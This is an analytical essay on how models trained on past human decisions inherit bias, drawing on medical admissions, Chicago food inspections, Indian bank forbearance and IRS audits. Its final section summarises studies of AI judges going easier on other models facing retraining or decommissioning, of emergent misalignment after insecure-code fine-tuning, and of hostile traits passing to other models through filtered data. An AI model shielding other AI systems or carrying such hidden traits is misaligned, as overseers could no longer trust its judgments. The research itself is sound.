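The discrimination wasn't apparent from the school's overall figures either. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such percentages are hard to interpret without the corresponding share of applicants. The Commission therefore recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form. Similarly, a regulator can't check whether a model favours banks that pay the highest fees or have a politician's support unless its files show which banks those are.

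### Chicago's inspection model

Chicago has more than 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses, and about three dozen inspectors. On each routine inspection, they list the violations they find. The most serious, called critical, are immediate health hazards, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. The city wanted to find these sooner by first visiting the businesses most likely to have them. In July 2015 it announced in a press release, *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections*, that it was using a predictive model.

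Analysts had fitted the model to 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014. It estimated the probability that an inspector would cite at least one critical violation. The model was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Ten inputs described the restaurant and its surroundings, such as past violations, the time since the last visit and local burglaries. The other six inputs recorded which of six groups the inspector belonged to. The city formed these groups to protect inspectors' identities and named them after its train lines.

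To test the model, the analysts reordered 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014 on paper, putting those with the highest predicted risk first. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, inspectors following this order would have found critical violations about seven and a half days earlier on average. The first half of the visits would have covered 178 of the 258 restaurants with critical violations, instead of 141.

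*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) examined the model using the code and data that the city had published. The inspector groups had the largest weights, including +1.555 for the "purple" group and −1.306 for the "brown" group. Purple inspectors had cited critical violations in 40.6% of their inspections in the training data, and brown inspectors in 2.4%. A serious and a critical violation at the last visit together added only 0.729.

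The effect is easiest to see with three invented restaurants. Suppose all the other inputs are the same and add up to −2.

| Inspector group | Violations at the last visit | Predicted chance of a critical violation |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | None | 39% |
| Brown | None | 4% |
| Brown | Serious and critical | 7% |

The restaurant with a clean record gets a visit long before the one with two kinds of violation. In the city's test, the model put all 99 restaurants linked to purple inspectors among the first 234 visits.

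Published accounts disagree about what the inspector input means. Kannan and colleagues describe it as the group of the inspector who made the previous visit. The city lists "Inspector assigned" among its predictors, and the later *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) interprets the input as the inspector making the predicted visit. Of the 99 purple restaurants, 43% had a critical violation, close to the purple inspectors' own rate. That fits the second reading better, unless the same inspectors usually returned to the same places. If the second reading is right, the model was partly predicting how the city's inspectors would behave.

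### Strict inspectors or risky restaurants?

A high citation rate could mean that purple inspectors were strict or that they were sent to worse restaurants. To find out which, Singh and colleagues looked at restaurants that more than one group had inspected, much as economists compared state and federal examiners at the same banks. At these restaurants, purple inspectors still cited critical violations 40.2% of the time and brown inspectors 2.5%, so most of the gap came from the inspectors.

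This casts doubt on the city's claimed gain. Two inspectors might each visit 100 equally risky restaurants, with the strict one citing 40 and the lenient one citing two. If they work at the same time, about half of the 42 citations come in the first half of the visits. A model that schedules all the strict inspector's visits first would put 40 of the citations, or 95%, in that half without identifying any riskier restaurants.

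Something like this probably happened in Chicago's test. The purple restaurants made up 43 of the 258 with violations, and the model moved all 43 into the first half. If these had originally been spread over the two months like the rest, about 24 would have been in the first half anyway. The other 19 or so are about half of the 37 extra restaurants the city reported. Some of them might have moved forward for other reasons, so this is a rough estimate.

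The test also assumed that the same inspector would make each rescheduled visit. Purple inspectors could not have made all their visits in the first weeks while the others waited, and if brown inspectors had taken over some of those visits, they would probably have issued fewer citations.

The reordering also affected neighbourhoods differently. Purple inspectors worked mostly in the north and centre of the city. In simulations over 16 two-month periods, inspectors following the original order of visits found violations at about the same speed in all nine regions. Under the model's order, finding violations took at least ten days longer than the average in two regions.

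### Taking the inspector out

Kannan and colleagues recommended that the city stop using the inspector groups, because a restaurant cannot choose its inspector, but they did not test the change. Singh and colleagues tested that change and several alternatives.

| Change | Gap between inspector groups in how soon violations were found |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model without the inspector groups | Smaller, but purple still earliest and brown latest |
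| Retrain it with a limit on how closely its scores may track the groups | Smaller again, though regions still differed |
| Keep the model but hide the group when scoring a restaurant | Smaller, but purple still earliest and brown latest |
| Keep the model but rank each group's visits separately | Almost none |

Removing the input did not remove its influence because other inputs were correlated with it. Past violations are probably one of these inputs, since a strict inspector records more of them.

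Ranking each group's visits separately worked best because it never compared restaurants scored under different standards. It gave up some of the model's speed, though part of that speed may not have been real. The method also does not change the standards themselves. A restaurant that an inspector in the brown group passed may be dirtier than one that an inspector in the purple group cited, and the ranking would not show it.

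The data also don't show which group was right. An inspector can help the owner fix a problem on the spot instead of citing it, so a low citation rate doesn't prove that the inspector missed anything.

Results after the launch did not show whether the model worked. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that if it caught problems earlier, inspections prompted by complaints should not find more critical violations than before. But citation rates rose after the start of 2015 in both routine and complaint inspections. Stricter inspector training or changes in which restaurants were open could explain the rise. Health department staff told the researchers that it might be due to changes made to the inspection program after feedback from the state.

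Better evidence may have to come from outside the inspectors' files. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (Bhat, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) examined eight restaurants in Santa Clara County, California, that officials had closed because of vermin. A score based only on past inspections flagged none of them in advance. When the researchers added customer reviews posted since the last inspection, sorted by a language model, the system flagged seven, on average 117 days before closure. The reviews did not depend on how strict the last inspector had been, but inspectors' decisions still determined which restaurants counted as failures, and eight cases are too few to establish how well this works in general.

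### Reading the rule

The two cases call for different checks. Chicago's inspectors disagreed with one another, so comparing their results at the same restaurants revealed the problem. At St George's the selectors shared the bias, so comparing their decisions would not have exposed it, and removing a label identifying the selector would not have corrected it.

According to IEEE Spectrum, discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and St George's was caught only because its bias was part of a program. Franglen had written down a penalty of 15 points for a foreign name, which a selector who disliked such names never had to do. Chicago's formula was also easy to inspect, with one published weight for each input.

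A large neural network has no such line. It may have billions of weights, and the effect of a surname can be spread across many of them. An auditor can still repeat Collier's experiment by changing one detail of a file and comparing the outputs. For a bank examiner's model, that might mean replacing a large bank's name with a small one's. But the auditor has to guess which detail matters and then change everything else in the file that reveals it. A bank's size and products would usually identify it even with the name changed.

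Being able to inspect a program's rules helps only if someone does so. The school used its program for about four years after 1982. The Commission criticised staff because many did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. It recommended that everyone involved in selection find out how such a program works, and that no single person control any stage of the process.

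### From applicants and restaurants to powerful firms

A program fitted to past decisions can reproduce a bias in them whatever its cause. Neither of these cases involves forbearance towards a powerful firm. The applicants St George's rejected had no influence over the school, and nobody has shown that Chicago's milder inspectors were protecting well-connected restaurants. But if examiners regularly gave a 2 to large banks that deserved a 3, a model could match their ratings 95% of the time and pass the test that St George's used.

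Regulators' leniency would probably be harder to expose than the bias at St George's. Evans's screen had fields for race and sex, while bank files seldom record political pressure. Under British law, neither race nor sex should have affected an applicant's chances, but regulators still argue about how much patience to show a weak bank.

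## India's bank review and random US tax audits: checking decisions by inspecting again

An agency that wants to know how lenient its past decisions were can inspect again. In 2015 India's central bank re-examined loans that banks had reported as sound. In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns, including many that look correct. A second inspection can reveal leniency that all the original decision-makers shared, which comparing their decisions would miss. But it works only if the new inspectors don't share that leniency.

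### Bad loans that counted as good

When a borrower falls behind, a bank may restructure the loan, for example by allowing more time to repay. Before August 2008, Indian banks generally had to count a restructured loan as non-performing, or bad, and set aside money for the likely loss, which reduced their profit and so their capital. As the global financial crisis spread, the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises the country's banks, let them restructure loans without counting the loans as bad or setting aside this money. The concession lasted until April 2015.

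The Government of India's *Regulatory Forbearance*, a chapter of its Economic Survey for 2020–21, explains the effect with a bank that has capital of 12% and restructures a tenth of its loans. Say the bank has lent 1,000 rupees and has 120 in capital. If it set aside 70% of the restructured loans, the share that a Reserve Bank committee used in 2014, its capital would fall to 50 rupees, or about 5.4% of the remaining loans, below the required minimum of 9%. Under the concession the bank could still report 12%, much as insolvent US thrifts had reported healthy capital in the 1980s. The committee estimated that setting aside the same share of restructured loans at all government-owned banks would cut their core capital by 2.78 trillion rupees.

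The concession may have done little harm at first. A study by Mannil, Nishesh and Tantri, reported in the survey, compared how different banks treated the same borrower in the same year. Banks with many crisis-hit customers had the most use for the concession. From 2009 to 2011, these banks did not restructure significantly more of a given firm's debt than other banks did. From 2012 to 2015, after the economy had recovered, they restructured about 35 million rupees more per firm each year. The survey concludes that they had become careless about which borrowers they helped.

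Restructured loans grew from 0.74% of all bank loans in the year to March 2008 to 6.94% in the year to March 2015. Restructuring also seemed to help borrowers less under the concession. Among firms whose loans banks restructured between 2002 and 2006, the share in default was 6% higher in the two years after restructuring than in the two years before. Among firms whose loans were restructured under the concession, it was 51% higher.

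Banks also had reason to keep lending to firms that could not repay. A new loan lets such a firm pay off an old one, so the bank avoids reporting a loss. The share of new loans going to firms whose profits did not cover their interest rose from 5% in 2007–08 to 27% in 2014–15. Part of that rise could reflect falling profits across the economy, so the survey also measured the share going to the weakest 25% of firms in each year. That share rose from 20% to 43%.

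Economists call these firms zombies. In *The Unholy Trinity* (2021), Chari, Jain and Kulkarni matched Indian banks' records to those of their borrowers and found that in industries with many failing firms, healthy firms got less credit and the weakest got more. In a later version, Chari and Jain (2023) found that, relative to private banks, government-owned banks increased their lending to firms at risk of insolvency.

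Japanese banks had done much the same after property and share prices collapsed in the early 1990s. Bhamidipati, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) cite the standard studies of Japan, by Peek and Rosengren and by Caballero and colleagues, as evidence that zombie lending, which diverts credit from more productive firms, can continue long after a crisis.

### What the 2015 review found and missed

When the Reserve Bank withdrew the concession, it began an asset quality review, in which it assessed for itself which loans were bad. Banks' reported bad loans rose sharply.

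| Year to March | Stage | Bad loans as a share of all loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Before the concession | 2.2% |
| 2015 | Last year of the concession | 4.3% |
| 2016 | First year of the review | 7.5% |
| 2018 | Peak, a year after the review's deadline | 11.2% |

The review probably did not cause all of the increase after 2016. In February 2018, the Reserve Bank took away lenders' discretion over which loans to report as bad, according to *Unearthing Zombies*, by Kulkarni, Ritadhi and colleagues. The paper also finds that a 2016 bankruptcy law had done little by itself to make banks admit bad loans, especially banks with low capital.

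Much of the problem was visible before anyone re-inspected a loan. In March 2015, reported bad loans and restructured loans together came to about 11.2% of all lending, the same as the later peak in reported bad loans. The exact match is a coincidence, since some restructured borrowers presumably recovered and some other loans went bad. Banks had to disclose restructuring, so a model could have used it as an input. But the model would also have needed the review's labels, because training on the banks' own classifications would have taught it that restructured loans were sound.

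Banks did not have to disclose that they had made a new loan to keep an old one from defaulting, and the review mostly missed this practice. The survey describes a business group whose most troubled company received no new bank loans from the 2013 financial year onward. Over three years, the same banks and others lent 22.4 billion rupees to a profitable company in the group, and that company could have passed the money to the troubled one.

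Across banks, the survey found a moderate correlation (0.45) between the bad loans that the Reserve Bank had added and the loans that the bank had restructured. The added bad loans had almost no correlation with two measures of disguised support: lending to zombie companies and lending to companies related to them.

Yes Bank, a private lender, shows how much the review could miss. The Reserve Bank found unreported bad loans equal to only about 5% of the bank's lending, while the measures of disguised support were between 38% and 52%. Those measures may overstate the support, because a firm whose profits don't cover its interest may simply be building a factory. But Yes Bank's reported bad loans rose from 0.76% in March 2016 to 16.8% in March 2020, and the Reserve Bank had to rescue it. According to the survey, most of the loans behind this rise dated from the years of the concession.

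A model trained on the review's findings would therefore have better labels for restructured loans, but it would still learn that most of Yes Bank's lending was sound. Comparing the banks' reports with the review, like comparing state and federal examiners, measures only the difference between two standards. That difference equals the banks' full leniency only if the review was not lenient at all.

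### A review without new capital

Critics object mainly to the review's timing and to the lack of money behind it. By 2011 India's economy had recovered, and the Government of India's survey says the concession should have ended then. It also says the Reserve Bank "dragged its feet" after its own committee warned in May 2014 about hidden bad loans. The Reserve Bank acted when the economy was calm, and it expected investors to supply capital once they could trust the banks' accounts. The review did not require banks to raise capital, and it came with no explicit public guarantee to cover any shortfall.

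Investors did not fill the capital shortfall either. In *Bank Cleanups, Capitalization, and Lending* (2020), Chopra, Subramanian and Tantri found that the review left banks short of capital, so they lent less to healthy firms and took more risks on zombie firms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the losses the review exposed reduced a bank's lending by as much as 4%. The government had planned to put about 700 billion rupees into its banks over four years but ended up providing 2.5 trillion. Tantri told BloombergQuint that new capital should have been part of the review, as it had been in Japan's and America's bank rescues.

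The Reserve Bank had considered the question. Raghuram Rajan, its governor, said in 2016 that the government's commitments would cover "all reasonable scenarios". That forecast proved wrong, but a central bank cannot allocate public money to banks by itself. The survey warns against hindsight, since a bad outcome does not prove bad judgement or bad faith. It also says that India's experience is no argument against such reviews, and that a regulator should carry them out as soon as forbearance ends.

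Much of this criticism comes from the same few people. Subramanian, who wrote the study with Chopra and colleagues, was India's Chief Economic Adviser from 2018 to 2021, when the government published the survey. Tantri worked on several of the other studies the survey cites. The government also owned many of the banks and was responsible for their capital, which gave it a reason to blame the central bank.

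The survey's international evidence is weaker still. It compares nine large economies where bad loans peaked in 2009 or 2010 with seven where they peaked between 2015 and 2019. Compared with the decade before the crisis, average growth fell by 0.8 percentage points in the first group and 1.7 in the second. But the second group includes Italy and Portugal, which had their own debt crisis, and India, where growth fell by only 0.3 points.

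The shortage of capital also affects later training data. A bank without enough capital to absorb its losses has a new reason to hide them, so the records may become biased again soon after a review.

### Selective labels in tax audits

The IRS could not audit every US tax return, because Americans file nearly 150 million a year. It audited about 0.5% of those filed for 2014. For the rest, it has only what taxpayers reported and what employers, banks and other agencies sent in. The tax files therefore have the selective-labels problem, and the audited returns are not typical, because the IRS had reasons for choosing them.

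Suppose 2,000 people file returns. Half claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, and half report income from a business. Auditors are good at spotting suspicious credit claims, but have little information to help them choose which business returns to audit.

| | Credit claims | Business returns |
|---|---|---|
| Returns filed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Returns that contain an error | 200 | 300 |
| Returns that the agency audits | 100 | 10 |
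| Errors that the auditors find | 40 | 3 |
| Error rate among audited returns | 40% | 30% |
| True error rate | 20% | 30% |

In the audit files, credit claims appear more likely to be wrong than business returns, although the opposite is true. A model fitted to these files without the clues that the auditors used would rank the two in the wrong order. Treating every unaudited return as correct would make this error worse, because the apparent error rates would then be 4% for credit claims and 0.3% for business returns. A tax agency that followed the model would send even more auditors to credit claims, and their findings would seem to confirm the model's advice.

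Auditing more returns chosen in the same way would not correct this. But if the agency audited 100 randomly chosen returns of each type, it would find about 20 errors among the credit claims and 30 among the business returns.

The results of ordinary audits can also be misleading. The IRS usually uses mail to audit claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low- and middle-income workers, and it generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a study which found that in up to 75% of these mail audits, the IRS ruled against taxpayers because they didn't reply, the letter never reached them or their evidence was insufficient. A model trained on such rulings would partly learn to predict who doesn't reply.

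### The National Research Program

The IRS measures errors across the whole population through its National Research Program, which checks a random sample of returns almost line by line. The program covered 71,878 returns from 2010 to 2014, or about 14,000 a year. It samples some groups more heavily than others, so analysts weight the results to represent all taxpayers.

These random audits show that the share of people who understate their tax rises with income, and that the largest errors are among the highest earners. But in its ordinary audits in 2014, the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group with incomes below nearly $1 million. For people earning between $1 million and $5 million, the audit rate fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016, as the agency lost funding and specialist staff.

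Politics also shaped the pattern. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, trace the heavy auditing of the Earned Income Tax Credit to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding and the Clinton administration agreed to police it more strictly. A model that learned from ordinary audits which returns to examine would reproduce the effects of that deal and of the budget cuts, although neither appears in any taxpayer's file.

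### Frequent errors or large ones

Random audits can show which returns were wrong and by how much, but someone still has to decide what the model should predict. Suppose one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing an extra $500, and another has a 40% chance of owing an extra $50,000. If the model predicts the chance of an error, the first taxpayer goes to the top of the audit list. If it predicts the expected amount owed, the second does, because their expected amount is $20,000 and the first taxpayer's is $475.

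Black and colleagues tested this choice on the random audits. They trained models on three-quarters of the data and used the rest to estimate what would happen if each model picked 0.644% of all taxpayers to audit, the average rate from 2010 to 2014. One model was a simple formula like those the IRS has traditionally used. The others included random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

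| Model | What it predicts | Extra tax found per year | Audits that find no significant error | Cost of the audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | Chance of an error above $200 | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Chance of an error above $200 | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Size of the error | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The random forest that predicted the chance of an error would have wasted fewer than 4% of its audits, but it found half as much tax as the simple formula. It chose mostly people with lower-middle and middle incomes, whose errors are easier to predict, and nobody in the richest fifth. Predicting the size of the error instead moved audits towards the rich and more than tripled the tax found, although more honest taxpayers would have faced an audit.

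Black and colleagues also tried to correct the first random forest without changing its target. They required it to treat income groups alike, using three common definitions of fairness. The tax found fell to between $0.5 billion and $2.8 billion, and the model still audited too few people with the highest incomes. Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises reduced the tax found only slightly, but the model still found less than a third as much tax as the one that predicted amounts.

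The better target depends on the agency's budget. An audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When Black and colleagues fixed total spending at $125 million, rather than the number of audits, audits chosen by predicted amount found $2.2 billion, while those chosen by the predicted chance of an error found $3.7 billion. Ranking returns by the tax found per dollar spent gave far higher totals, but sent almost all the audits to people with low incomes. These figures leave out what an audit costs the taxpayer, and the IRS's actual models are confidential.

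Bank supervisors face a similar choice between predicting failures and predicting losses. A model that predicts which banks will fail gives a village bank's failure the same weight as Washington Mutual's. Training it to predict the deposit insurer's losses would send more examiners to large banks, where Agarwal and colleagues found state examiners most lenient.

### Racial disparity and the prediction target

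The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, and its audit selection software does not use it. Elzayn and colleagues estimated race from people's names and neighbourhoods, and checked the estimates against voter records in North Carolina. They estimate that for 2014 the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The two ends of this range come from formulas that should err in opposite directions, so the true figure probably lies between them.

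Roughly 70% of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, because the IRS audited Black claimants about three to four times as often as other claimants. Only about a fifth arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit and the IRS audits claimants more often than other people.

Black claimants did tend to understate their tax by larger amounts, but the IRS audited them more often even when the amounts were similar. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate different ways of choosing claimants for audit, keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45%.

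| How the agency selects claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of unreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total of unreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reverses the gap. The main IRS program for auditing these claimants looked for people who had claimed credits they were not entitled to. Such errors usually concern children, because a child must live with the claimant for more than half the year and meet other conditions. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others made an error about a dependent. They suggest lower marriage rates among Black Americans contribute to the difference, since the rules can stop people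 from claiming an unmarried partner's child.

The largest amounts of unreported tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. These people are disproportionately not Black. A system that looks only for overclaimed credits gives them low priority, because the credit is a small part of what they owe.

The target explains only part of the gap between the two groups. With perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits, the gap would be about 1.1 percentage points, but with predictions it is about 1.75. The prediction errors may partly reflect the available data. For example, birth certificates for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's details, which the IRS uses to check claims.

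Looking for all unreported tax would also change the auditors' work. The average audit cost $23 for most claimants, but $370 for those with substantial business income. If the number of audits stayed the same, this change would raise that group's share of audits from 3% to 93% and increase the total cost nearly tenfold. The additional tax found would be much larger than the additional cost, but the IRS would need more trained auditors or have to do fewer audits.

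In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Werfel, wrote to the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers may make up a larger share of those audited than of the population. The agency was considering whether to target wider tax problems instead of overclaimed credits. That September, the IRS (2023) said that its own work had confirmed the general findings. It had begun changing how it selected claimants for audit, and tests suggested that the changes would reduce the disparity while finding more tax per dollar spent.

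The IRS also promised to make substantially fewer mail audits of several credits in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Accounting Today's *IRS to reduce audits of EITC claimants*. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers* reports that Werfel later said the agency had acted to "dramatically reduce" the number.

None of this shows that IRS auditors wanted to spare wealthy tax evaders. But a model can favour wealthy evaders even when every label in its training data is correct, if the agency has trained it to detect something else.

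### Choosing between a full review and random audits

A full review suits an agency that suspects large hidden losses at a few firms, because it can cover every big bank and so won't miss the worst one by chance. But it takes years, and its findings soon go out of date. India's review was due to finish by March 2017, yet banks' provisions for bad loans doubled in the following financial year.

Random inspections are cheaper and can continue indefinitely, so they also show whether leniency is growing. They measure common problems well. Suppose an agency with 4,000 banks re-examines 100 of them at random each year, and a fifth of all its ratings are too mild. It should find about 20 ratings that are too mild, give or take four. But if only ten of the 4,000 banks are hiding fatal losses, there is a 78% chance that the sample will miss them all. The agency could reduce this risk by sampling large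 banks more heavily and weighting the results, as the IRS does with tax returns.

Inspectors have to be able to recognise the problem, whichever method an agency uses. India's review caught few of the disguised loans. The IRS's random audits miss some evasion by people with high incomes, so even a model trained on those audits could be too lenient with the rich.

The inspectors must also be free of the pressure that affected the original decisions. The Reserve Bank reviewed the results of its own concession, and during the review its governor said publicly that the capital already promised would be enough. Random selection stops officials from steering inspectors away from a favoured firm, but they can still soften the report. If the Office of Thrift Supervision had picked Washington Mutual for re-examination at random in 2008, the findings could still have gone to the regional director who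 approved the bank's own draft agreement.

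## Language models trained on flawed human judgments

A second inspection can measure the leniency in an archive, but not how much of it a language model would learn. No published study appears to have trained a language model on a bank regulator's decisions and measured its leniency. The best evidence comes from experiments with other flawed training data. In some, models dropped the flaws, and in others they copied them or extended them to tasks the data never covered.

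### The nearest studies

*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) examined language models' decisions in immigration cases and called the models' biases in public administration an "under-explored area". The closest work on finance is about lenders and complaints rather than supervision.

*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) took an existing small language model and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on US mortgage applications. The fine-tuned model beat the much larger GPT-5 on "decision correctness". But mortgage data of this kind record what lenders decided, not whether they were right. GPT-5 could have lost marks for differing from a lender's mistaken decision, just as a fair program would have at St George's.

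In another study, *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two OpenAI models judged complaints about banks. The researchers told the models to be impartial but also gave them banks' typical findings as a benchmark: 66% of complaints need no action, 31% need a correction without payment and 3% need compensation. Banks make these findings about complaints against themselves, so a model that aimed for the same percentages would be deferring to the banks even without any training on their files.

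*LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors* (2025) describes a search tool for euro-area supervisors that retrieves past findings and corrective measures to keep new decisions consistent with similar earlier ones. If the earlier decisions were lenient, such a tool could also carry that leniency into new ones.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

A reward model reads a piece of text, such as a draft letter to a bank, and returns one number. Engineers could ask examiners to score drafts directly, but one examiner's 7 may be another's 5. So they ask which of two drafts is better, and convert the choices into scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

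*P* = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))].

*P* is the probability that an examiner chooses the first draft, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two drafts' scores. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the log loss on the examiners' recorded choices, so the difference between two scores settles at the log-odds of those choices.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no particular score marks the correct decision. If every examiner is biased in the same direction, that bias becomes part of the scores and can't be detected from the scores alone.

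Suppose examiners compare two letters to the same weak bank. The firm letter demands repairs by a fixed date, while the mild one accepts the managers' promise to improve. Examiners choose the mild letter 55% of the time. The reward model might then give the mild letter 1.2 and the firm one 1.0, because a difference of 0.2 corresponds to a 55% chance that the mild letter is chosen. The mild letter now always has the higher score, even though the examiners were almost evenly split.

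If engineers then train a second model on these scores, with the usual penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour, and the training works perfectly, the result is

odds after = odds before × exp[(*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*k*],

where the odds are those of writing the mild letter rather than the firm one, and *k* is the weight of the penalty. The starting odds matter because engineers often train the model to imitate past letters first. A model that has already learned to write the mild letter 55% of the time counts the examiners' preference twice.

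| How engineers use the scores | Mild letters from a model that starts at 50% | Mild letters from a model that starts at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Training with a penalty weight of 1 | 55% | 60% |
| Training with a penalty weight of 0.1 | 88% | 90% |
| Training with a penalty weight of 0.05 | 98% | 99% |
| No further training, but sending the best-scoring of four drafts | 94% | 96% |

A reward model can also go wrong on text unlike anything the examiners compared. Suppose it has learned, from letters with at most three reassuring sentences about management, that each such sentence adds 0.2 to the score. The language model being trained could write a letter with ten. That letter would score 2 points more than a letter with none, and the formula would give an 88% chance that an examiner prefers it, although no examiner has ever seen such a letter.

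Regulators' files contain few real comparisons to train on. A rating of 2 records what the examiner signed but not the alternative the examiner rejected, so an engineer has to supply one. Drafts and final versions of the same report would provide both halves of a comparison. But managers may soften reports under pressure, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did when it reduced a finding about Washington Mutual's underwriting to a recommendation. A reward model fitted to such pairs would learn to prefer the softer text, whether the manager gave in to pressure or had good reason to tone down an exaggerated draft.

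AI models used as judges in place of humans can also be lenient. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested three AI judges on whether other models' answers were unsafe. The judges tended to find fewer answers unsafe when told that the other model might be retrained or decommissioned. In 58 of 72 comparisons, telling the judges about the consequences made them more lenient or made no difference. They also tended to be more lenient when the consequence was the other model's public release, although the researchers had expected them to be stricter.

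The judges' behavior resembles that of an examiner who hesitates to downgrade a bank because doing so could close it. The result would apply to bank supervision only if the judges responded to a bank's closure as they did to the fate of another AI, which the study did not test.

### Whether a stronger model outgrows its teacher's errors

A capable model might learn what its teachers were trying to do and ignore some of their mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2023 with a weaker model as the teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model that learned only from a GPT-2-level model's labels recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

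The gap is the difference between the teacher's accuracy and the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 90% with correct labels but gets 75% with the teacher's labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap. The gains were much smaller when Burns and colleagues trained reward models, which usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

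Whether a student model corrects its teacher's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that a student that is a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, inherits the parts of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 when it cannot represent the teachers' largest mistake and 6 when it can.

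Almost any model could represent leniency towards large banks, because every file includes the bank's size. An examiner's bad mood on a particular day leaves no trace in the inputs, so a model could not represent it. This is consistent with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which finds that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it comes close to the teacher's average prediction. Matching that average would smooth out the teacher's random variation but keep any consistent bias.

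Having several teachers does not solve the problem. Li and Cai point out that if the true answer changes and every teacher's error changes to offset it, all the labels stay the same. The comparison of state and federal examiners likewise could not reveal leniency that they shared.

They also construct two possible truths that fit the same labels. Without some correct labels, any method for predicting whether the student will beat its teacher is wrong at least half the time under one of the two. An engineer can use a modest number of correct labels to decide how much to trust each teacher, and the number needed depends on how many teachers there are, not on the student's size. But a weighted average of examiners is never stricter than the strictest of them. The proofs cover only linear students, not the fine-tuning of a whole language model.

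A language model has already learned much about banking before training on examination files, and that knowledge might offset the examiners' leniency. But the knowledge may also be biased, since some of it comes from what regulators and banks have published about themselves. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a model whose earlier knowledge and new labels are both biased, and concludes that mixing the two cannot generally recover the truth.

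Another possible remedy is to stop training early. Oh, Song and Yun (*From Linear to Nonlinear*, 2025) analysed simple neural networks mathematically and found that, with plenty of data, a student model corrected its teacher's labels early in training but could get worse with more training. Stopping early would help with bank ratings only if a model learned the examiners' leniency later than the rest of their practice, but it could learn a habit as simple as giving every large bank a 2 near the start of training.

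*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) addresses teachers with systematic biases. It proposes retraining the student on the cases where the student is most confident. But a model fitted to examiners' ratings is most confident where the examiners agreed. If they had spared nearly every large bank with a certain weakness, retraining would keep those cases and might drop the few where an examiner had dissented.

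A stronger model could avoid copying regulators' leniency only if it had learned the correct standard elsewhere and the leniency were hard to predict from the case files, but shared leniency will often be easy to predict.

### When a narrow flaw spreads

Training on one kind of bad conduct can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

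In a comparison version, the user asked for the insecure code and said it was for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the model trained on it did not become hostile. The lesson learned in training seems to have depended on whether giving the user flawed code betrayed them.

For this to happen with regulatory files, a model would have to learn to treat lenient ratings as a betrayal of the public. That seems unlikely when the leniency is mild and the examiner gives a reason for it. An archive also contains many correct decisions, whereas every example in the main experiment was bad. The more likely danger is that the model will be lenient in the same limited way as the examiners but otherwise behave normally, so a general safety test would not reveal the problem. However, the reason given in the comparison version was genuine, so the experiment does not show what a model learns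 from excuses that other parts of the file contradict.

Filtering the data might not remove a flaw. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on what was left. When asked for its favourite animal, the second copy named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. Hostile behaviour also passed from one model to another in this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

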